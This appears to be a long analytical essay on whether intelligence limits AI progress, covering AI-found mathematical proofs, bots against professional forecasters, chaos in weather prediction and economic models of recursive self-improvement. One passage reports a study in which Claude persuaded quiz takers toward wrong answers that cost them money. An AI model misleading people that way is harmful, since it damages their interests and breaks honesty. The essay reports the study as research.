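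Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, the probability of a resolution before 2028 on a prediction market rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. He thinks the market overreacted, but that 5 per cent was too low. Earlier forecasts for mathematics were far too cautious, which is some reason to agree with Aaronson. But solving one hard problem is weak evidence about how close another is to being solved, particularly when nobody can name a promising approach.

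### What the proofs are worth

These results have had little practical value so far. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so the Navier–Stokes blow-up changes nothing for aircraft designers at present. Kovac's *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* reports that applications may be years away, if they come at all. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that the Riemann proof doesn't break RSA encryption, because a better estimate of how many primes there are doesn't reveal the factors of a particular number. Number theorists gain more, since many of their theorems had been proved only on the assumption that the hypothesis was true.

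Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by three-quarters each year. At that rate, a search that cost $4 million in 2026 would cost about $4 in 2036.

### Work without a cheap check

The mathematical results do not refute Mukunda's version of the sceptical argument, which is that people apply intelligence first where feedback is fast and clear, leaving the problems where it is worth less. On this account, the returns to intelligence fall when checking is slow or unreliable, whether or not anyone knows the answer. This applies to parts of mathematics too, because no program can certify that an explanation is clear, a definition is useful or a question is worth asking.

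The models' explanations have been much worse than their proofs. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and described one of the papers the two released as "AI slop". Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The same collaboration had produced a flawless formal proof of the same theorem.

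The difficulty of understanding these proofs may be temporary. Number theorists began to make sense of the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks. Aaronson expects the ideas in the full proof to take years to distil, while Alpöge thinks others will simplify it massively, perhaps immediately. Persiflage tells students that the goal of mathematics is understanding, not racing to prove something first by pressing a button.

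People still choose most of the questions. OpenAI's staff picked the prize problems, decided which versions to try and moved the agents to a version when it looked promising. Noahpinion predicts that mathematicians will keep their jobs, partly because someone has to tell AI what mathematics people want and why.

One small piece of evidence suggests that models can do some of this. In August, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but while trying it found a new result that nobody had asked for. Anthropic says the model offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then worked out what was new in it and how it related to earlier work.

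## Forecasting world events

Forecasting is a good test of the view that the world, rather than the mind, limits what intelligence can achieve. A mathematician who can't prove a theorem may only need to think harder, but thinking harder won't reveal what a president will do next month if the president hasn't decided yet. Forecasts are also fairly easy to score, because the event eventually either happens or doesn't.

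### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think people's main disadvantage against machines is speed. Speed decides chess games, so a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than copy its moves. But most real work doesn't depend on fast reactions or long calculations. When it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

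In many other areas, Narayanan and Kapoor think the remaining mistakes are mostly irreducible error, caused by randomness in the events themselves. This error is similar to the minimum below which a language model's loss cannot fall. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools.

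The argument holds only if much of the error is irreducible and trained people have already removed most of the rest. The essay gives little evidence for the second premise. Speed may also matter more in forecasting than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, since a machine can read the day's news on hundreds of questions and revise every forecast each morning.

The prediction is also somewhat vague. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a lead would be meaningful, and they admit they don't know how much to allow for familiar human failings such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. If a machine won only because it was better calibrated, Narayanan and Kapoor could dispute whether their prediction was wrong.

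They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They discount a study in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim and others could give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) later tested something closer to the prediction. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a persuader tried to steer them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded them more often than humans who earned a bonus for success, and when it argued for wrong answers, the quiz takers lost money. This counts somewhat against the prediction. But the stakes were small, and the human persuaders were not trained professionals. The quiz takers also thought they were choosing the right answer, and it is easier to mislead people in this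 way than to persuade them to do something they know will hurt them.

### The Brier score

Forecasters often measure their accuracy with a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For *N* yes-or-no questions it is:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

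Suppose that an event has a true chance of 70 per cent. A forecaster who says 70 per cent has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 60 per cent can expect 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. In general, if *p* is the true chance:

expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the part that a better forecaster could remove.

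| Forecast | Expected score if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

A perfect forecaster therefore looks only slightly better than a good one, and luck easily hides the difference. It would take about 340 questions like this one for the perfect forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error, the usual size of its random variation.

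The "true chance" in the formula depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone might find a way to sort these 70 per cent events into two equal groups, one with a chance of 90 per cent and the other with a chance of 50 per cent. The expected scores for the two groups would be 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. That is about a fifth lower than 0.21, the irreducible error for forecasters who can't tell the groups apart.

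A group of experts can reach the limit of its own methods and mistake it for the limit of the task. This has happened with roulette, which looks like pure chance. In 1961 the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took a concealed computer to a Las Vegas casino. By timing the ball and the wheel, they could predict where the ball would land well enough to expect a profit. Gamblers who ignored the timing had made no mistakes by their own standards, and more practice would not have helped them.

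### Professionals against bots

The forecasting site Metaculus runs the most careful comparison between people and machines. In each round, a team of ten professional forecasters and many AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the round that began in January 2026, Metaculus gave the bots 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. The bot team was made up of ten bots that had done well on the questions the professionals didn't answer. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus used each team's median forecast.

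Metaculus scores the teams with logarithms instead of squares. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the professionals gave the outcome about 22 per cent more probability than the bots did, for example 61 per cent when the bots gave 50. The table gives the average score for each round. The intervals for the earlier rounds come from a Metaculus report on 2025.

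| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then nearly caught up with the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals' latest lead at 0.26 points a question (*p* = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten.

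Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots didn't improve the result either. All 274 together scored −12.08 because the weak ones worsened the median.

These questions only partly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about geopolitics. In the spring, the bots beat the professionals on questions with numerical answers and lost on yes-or-no questions, but Metaculus warns that the samples were too small to trust.

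Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. By 20 August a bot led the summer Cup, and AI held five of the top ten places. The news agency AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places when the summer Cup ended in September, the first time an AI had won the competition.

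Winning a large open contest is a different achievement from beating a team, because the winner among hundreds of entrants is usually both skilled and lucky, whereas taking the median of a team's forecasts cancels much of the luck. Specialised engineering also matters. A simple bot that Metaculus built from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a news service ranked 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, but *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that it also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

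de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew a claim he had made a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has been working with Preseen, so he is not a neutral judge, but he was not the only one to expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recalls that the forecaster Nate Silver gave AI 10 to 15 years to match the top people, while the economist Tyler Cowen gave it one or two. Cowen seems to have been right.

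### The dispute over superforecasters

A superforecaster is a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, but the lead was too small to rule out luck.

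The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute compared those forecasts with newer systems' by a statistical extrapolation that it admits grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about teams, and the median forecast of people working mostly alone doesn't show how well a team would do.

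A harder problem is that forecasters can copy the market price, which the benchmark showed them. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August had scored worse than the price they were shown, and none had beaten it by more than luck could explain. A program that repeated the price would therefore have outscored most of them, so a high rank on these questions is weak evidence of good judgement.

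Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it. Before the cut of September 2025, superforecasters stayed at 100 per cent while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but their gain in Brier score was small. Moving from 92 to 100 per cent improves the score by 0.0064 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't. One such success isn't enough to tell whether the superforecasters knew more or were only bolder.

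### A shared ceiling or two lines crossing

The tie between professional forecasters and bots could mean that both have reached a limit on accuracy, or that one group is overtaking the other.

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction, favours the view that forecasting accuracy is close to a limit. The study found that prediction markets were only 3 per cent more accurate than a simple statistical model for American football games, and 6 per cent more accurate for films' box-office takings. If all the knowledge in a betting market adds so little to a simple model, there may not be much left to learn that would improve the forecasts.

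Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is a special case because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In the football data, the market's Brier score was only about 0.04 better than answering 50 per cent every time. On Metaculus, where most questions are about politics and world affairs, the professionals' score was about 0.13 better than that baseline. They removed about three times as much uncertainty as a forecaster could in football, so the football result can't set the limit for politics.

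The blogger Scott Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will forecast much better than the best people. To estimate how much better, he uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. He bases his estimate of the gain on the size of three earlier advances.

| If AI improves on the best people as much as... | AI's highest score | Its forecast where a market says 50% and the event happens |
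|---|---|---|
| prediction markets improved on simple statistics | 56 | 54% |
| the best forecasting team improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| chess programs improved on champions | 85 | 62% |

He calls some of this napkin arithmetic, and the analogies are not evidence that AI will make any of these gains, but they show how small even a large advance would look. If a machine were as far ahead of people at forecasting as Stockfish is at chess, its forecast would average 62 per cent where the market's was 50.

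A better reason to doubt that both teams have reached a ceiling is that they disagree. There is only one best probability for a given set of evidence, so two perfect forecasters with the same evidence would always give the same answer. The width of the spring interval implies that the teams' scores on a single question typically differed by about 18 points, roughly the difference in score between forecasts of 60 and 50 per cent. At least one team must therefore have used its evidence imperfectly, or each had evidence that the other lacked.

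In either case a combined forecast should do better. If two forecasters give probabilities *f* and *g*, the Brier score of their average is better than the average of their scores by exactly (*f* − *g*)²/4. For forecasts of 60 and 50 per cent, the difference is 0.0025. So forecasts can improve somewhat on the present level, although this calculation guarantees only a small gain.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help, and professional forecasters can consult bots. That defence holds only as long as people can improve on the bots' forecasts, and in chess people eventually stopped being able to improve on the computer's moves.

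If bots and professionals share a ceiling on accuracy near the present level, the bots' score should stay near zero for several rounds, even as their underlying models get much better at programming and mathematics. The two groups' forecasts should also move closer together, and averaging them should stop improving accuracy. If the bots are overtaking the professionals, the score should turn positive and keep rising. The improvement from −1.25 to −0.26 fits both accounts, since Wilson found that it could easily be due to chance.

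One more round may not settle whether the bots are ahead. The spring average, based on 99 questions, had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. A round of that size would be enough to detect a bot lead of four points, but Metaculus would need roughly 1,300 questions to detect a lead of one point. Pooling scores over several years would help, as would the new round with superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute planned for autumn 2026.

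### Chaos and the weather

Some events are hard to predict even though they aren't random. Consider a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8. The rule is easy to learn, but each step doubles any error in the starting number. If an instrument measures that number with an error of one part in a million, the error grows to about one part in a thousand after ten steps. After twenty, it is as large as the whole range, so the forecast is no better than a guess.

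Scientists call such a system chaotic. An instrument a thousand times as precise would allow only ten more steps of prediction. Precision has the same diminishing returns for prediction as compute has for intelligence in Altman's rule. More intelligence would not help here, because the forecaster already knows the system's rule perfectly.

The atmosphere is chaotic too. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Fuqing Zhang and colleagues, 2019) puts the practical limit for useful forecasts of day-to-day weather at around ten days. Measuring the starting conditions ten times as accurately would add up to five days, which corresponds to errors that double about every day and a half. Better measurements can't keep extending forecasts forever, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. An error in one thundercloud can spread within hours, while an error in the position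 of a storm system takes days to grow. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this leaves a finite limit, usually given as about two weeks, however good the instruments become.

Machine learning has improved weather forecasts within that limit. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), by Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes GenCast, a model trained on 40 years of past weather that forecasts up to 15 days ahead. GenCast beat the leading system based on physical equations, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures of accuracy. Meteorologists had refined such physics-based systems for decades without reaching the limit of forecast accuracy.

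In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. This suggests that the two-week limit may be too low, but nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used the later weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different model, its errors fell by only 21 per cent at best. Much of the adjustment evidently compensated for GraphCast's faults.

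Learned models may also be a poor guide to how far ahead the weather can be predicted. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) examined whether tiny errors grow in a learned model as they do in physical ones. The model they tested lacked the rapid early growth, so it wrongly implied that the weather could be predictable indefinitely. A model can make excellent ten-day forecasts and still be wrong about how much forecasts would improve with better instruments.

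Politics is harder to forecast than the weather in one respect. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* points out that governments react to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain. An army that learns its enemy expects an attack on Tuesday can attack on Wednesday instead, so publishing a forecast may make it false.

Chaos makes some things much harder to predict than others. Anyone can predict that London will be warmer in July than in January, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a particular day six months from now. And people who can act as events unfold don't need to predict far ahead. A ship's pilot can't predict every gust, but reaches the harbour by correcting the course after each one. Similarly, a machine that forecast elections no better than a professional could still have a large advantage if it detected changes sooner and responded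 better.

### New facts and cloud laws

The investor Clifford Sosin makes a broader argument about the limits of reasoning, which Sébastien summarises in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*. Reasoning fills the gaps between the scattered facts people know, but a smarter reasoner "doesn't produce new facts", in Sosin's words, quoted by Noahpinion. In mathematics, programming and law, the rules are consistent, so a good reasoner can get from the known facts to the answer. Biology, materials and economies are complex systems, in which reasoning can't replace an experiment.

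This is true in that nobody can deduce the result of a drug trial by reasoning alone. But better reasoning can reduce the number of facts one needs. In a game of guessing a whole number from one to a million with yes-or-no questions, a player who asks "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on needs about half a million questions on average. A player who halves the range each time needs about 20. This player still has to wait for every answer, and no strategy can reliably find the number with fewer than 20 questions.

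Forecasting bots also spend much of their effort collecting facts. The bot that won the spring 2026 contest searched several news and research services at once before giving a probability. Some of the bots' improvement may therefore come from finding more information that was already public, which would be consistent with Sosin's argument.

Sosin points out that nothing smaller than the universe could simulate it perfectly. But predictions can be useful without a perfect simulation, as weather forecasts are, so this limit is little help in estimating how much better than people a machine could be at forecasting.

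Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, suggests that people may already be close to the best possible at drawing conclusions from sparse evidence, so AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing where to have lunch. But he also thinks that some of what looks like noise may follow rules too complicated for anyone to state, which he calls "cloud laws". His main example is language. Researchers tried for decades to write down the rules by which people convey meaning, with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone stating the rules. Smith wonders whether economies, politics, turbulent air and plasmas also follow cloud laws.

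If he is right, part of the error that Narayanan and Kapoor call irreducible is like the gamblers' error at the roulette wheel. But language is a favourable example. People made it, and every child has to be able to learn it, so it was bound to contain patterns that a brain or a neural network could pick up. Wars and stock markets may not contain such patterns. GenCast is a somewhat better example, because it found patterns in the atmosphere that the physical forecasting systems had missed, although scientists had known the basic equations for more than a century.

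Learning a rule too complicated to state takes a lot of data. GenCast was trained on 40 years of global weather measurements, while Americans have held only 60 presidential elections, most of them before opinion polls existed. A machine looking for such rules in politics would have to learn mainly from other evidence, such as local votes, prices, speeches and news from many countries, which may not follow the same patterns. The clearest sign that it had found one would be that it consistently predicted elections better than professional forecasters using the same public information.

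## AI systems doing AI research

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that better AI systems are also better at AI research. To some extent, this is already true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own systems, though none can yet design a successor by itself. People call this recursive self-improvement but disagree about what counts. METR (2026) notes that some people mean any help a model gives in building the next one, while others mean only fully automated research or faster-than-exponential growth.

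A better model does more research, which brings the next model sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so the remaining ones are harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

### The growth equation

Economists often describe growth of this kind with one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

*A* is a measure of how capable AI is, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising. The constant *k* sets the overall speed, and *r* determines how much the speed depends on the level already reached. If *r* is 1, *A* grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before, so doublings take longer and longer if *r* is below 1 and less and less time if *r* is above 1. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

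| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.2 years | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 0.8 years | 8 weeks | 4.7 years |

In the bottom row, the doubling times never add up to more than about 5.3 years, however many doublings there are. *A* therefore passes every finite level by then, which mathematicians call a singularity. Chalmers's machines behave the same way, since each builds its successor in half the time the last one took. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The equation would stop fitting before then, though it might fit well over a very large range first.

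### Where *r* comes from

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that gives *r* a meaning:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

*L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* (delta) is how productive each one is. *λ* (lambda) reflects how much is lost when many people work at once. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. If *λ* is 1, nothing is lost. *β* (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

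With a fixed number of researchers, *r* is 1 − *β*, which is below 1. Steady exponential progress therefore requires more and more researchers, which growing populations and budgets have supplied until now.

AI could supply them too. Suppose that a program can do research as well as a person, and let *A* be its computational efficiency. If the program becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is compute. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

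d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

With compute held fixed, *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. It exceeds 1 whenever *λ* exceeds *β*.

If *λ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.5, doubling efficiency doubles the number of digital researchers, which multiplies their output by 2^0.8, or 1.74. It also makes the next percentage gain 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as hard to achieve. Efficiency therefore grows 1.74/1.41 = 1.23 times as fast as before, and *r* is 1.3. If the two values are swapped, the extra researchers multiply output by only 1.41 while the work gets 1.74 times as hard. Growth then slows by 19 per cent with each doubling of efficiency, and *r* is 0.7. These values are invented, but they show that modest differences in *λ* and *β* can determine whether there is an explosion or a slowdown.

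The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in other industries.

By itself, this figure supports the possibility of an intelligence explosion, although sceptics cite it as evidence against one. Transistor density doubled about twenty times over those four decades, a millionfold increase. If chips had designed their own successors and the number of digital researchers had risen in proportion to density, the workforce would have grown a millionfold, when it needed to grow only 18-fold. In Jones's equation with *λ* = 1, the chip data imply a *β* of about 0.2 and an *r* of about 1.8. It is less clear whether AI research works the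 same way, because researchers also need experiments, and chip factories can't be copied as digital researchers can.

### Growth without a singularity

In the standard equation, the rate of change of *A* is a power of *A*, so any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this depends on the choice of equation. If the rate is *A* × ln *A* instead, growth is still faster than any exponential, but *A* stays finite at all times. This could happen if *A* were the number of researchers and each one's contribution were proportional to the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another.

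Ord's more important point is that feedback comes in steps, because a new model can't do research until it has been trained. He calls the time one loop takes the generation time.

If each generation adds the square of its own capability, *A*, to produce the next, *A* would rise from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.26 million. At six months per generation, this would take two and a half years. If *A* grew continuously under the same rule, it would pass every finite level within the first six months. With separate generations, *A* stays finite over any finite period, because only a finite number of generations fit into that period and each adds a finite amount.

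A singularity requires the time between AI generations to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Halving the time with each generation would be fast enough. If generations instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity however much each generation improves on the last.

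The time each round of improvement takes varies widely. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months to design, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the feedback loops by what AI improves: software, chip designs or chip production. The fastest loops will probably run out of improvements first. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its harness will stop gaining much if the model inside stays the same.

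Ord thinks growth is more likely to go through several phases. As AI takes over the research, each generation of AI takes less time to develop, and growth is faster than exponential. Once that time can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential, though still very fast, and later levels off. He warns that this doesn't make the process safe. Even without an intelligence explosion, if AI made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

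### Ceilings, and what is growing

Discussions of an intelligence explosion often assume that it would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence itself. Ord lists several lower ceilings.

| Ceiling | Why progress could stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner needs experiments and can't predict every chaotic system |
| Resources | The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it is slow |
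| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits of computing |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same compute |
| Training data | Much knowledge was never written down, so a very intelligent system might be unable to learn some skills |
| The starting system | A flaw in the first AI could stall the process before any of the other limits |

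Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

The derivation of *r* also leaves out intelligence. *A* was the efficiency of a program that works as well as a person, so the digital researchers become cheaper and more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion", which in Bostrom's terms would produce a collective superintelligence rather than a quality superintelligence. Ord treats the model as a lower bound because the digital researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Modelling that would require a numerical measure of intelligence.

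Some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every 10 hours of work, then one in every 100, then one in every 1,000, and finally none. The average time between mistakes rises to infinity, while reliability only reaches 100 per cent. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but a system that achieved it might still be bad at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

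### How strong the loop is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or compute. They break the feedback loop into three links and estimate each:

1. Better algorithms make models more capable. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
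2. More capable models make research more productive.
3. More research makes algorithms better. Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the economists assume that doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency.

The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 ECI points are enough to double research effort, because each doubling of efficiency then leads to another. That requires each point to make research about 15 per cent more productive, but engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest about 9 per cent. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about half, and the loop has roughly 60 per cent of the strength it needs.

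Tom Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and say that the 9 per cent has been rising. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. An error in the third link could have the opposite effect, because if research inputs have been growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of research produces less than the economists assume. METR, where Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill are researchers, considers the second link the least certain. Cunningham and colleagues can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

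The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses the same model to argue that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Part of his case is that heavier use of AI has brought little extra research. At OpenAI, tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments rose only 1.6-fold, or about 7 per cent more experiments for each doubling of tokens. However, the number of experiments is a poor measure of research, because it depends on how many chips are free, and agents may have made each experiment more useful.

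A loop that is too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress. At 0.6 of the required strength, an improvement of one unit leads to a further 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 including the original unit. Progress would settle at 2.5 times its pace without the loop and stay there as long as staff and compute kept growing as before. At Naam's figure of 0.1 to 0.2, the final pace would be only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast.

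The loop could also be strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI will help with some parts of training more than others. If a process uses half of the hardware's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. If AI can't improve a step that uses half the computation in training, eliminating the rest only halves the total, which is an example of Amdahl's law. The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI getting much better at improving algorithms but not at most other work in the economy.

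### Teams of agents

Jones's *λ* matters more for AI than for human researchers, because a company can start a million copies of a model in an afternoon. If *λ* is 0.5, a billion agents get as much done as 32,000 would if none of their work overlapped, and if *λ* is 0.1, they get as much done as eight would.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that the true returns are nearer the low end. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents solve many problems faster, but their advantage shrinks very quickly on harder problems and may disappear. By contrast, he says, studies that predict an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains from running agents in parallel. He also says he would like more experimental data.

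The gains from adding more agents might run out. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem in one half of a set and no chance of solving those in the other half. Ten agents working separately would solve about 5 per cent of the set, 100 would solve 32 per cent, and 1,000 would solve 50 per cent, as would a million. To solve more, the agents would have to build on one another's work, or the model itself would have to improve.

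Coordination also creates inefficiencies. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that the more compute and agents a laboratory uses on a problem, the more loss and repetition it will see, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect.

The case against swarms is weaker for AI research than for hard puzzles. If a thousand agents reach the same result as one agent in a tenth of the time, they shorten Ord's generation time, even though they are no more intelligent. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which took a group of about 10,000 agents, shows that a large team can finish something very hard, but it doesn't give a value for *λ* because there is no comparison with agents working alone.

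### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of these estimates use public data, but the companies know much more about their own research. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records. METR took no payment for this work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

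METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

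Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration did not occur.

METR guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, though it thinks other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

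The result surprised some well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out the view that there was a single jump in the spring and otherwise no change of pace, though someone who looked only at released models could still hold it.

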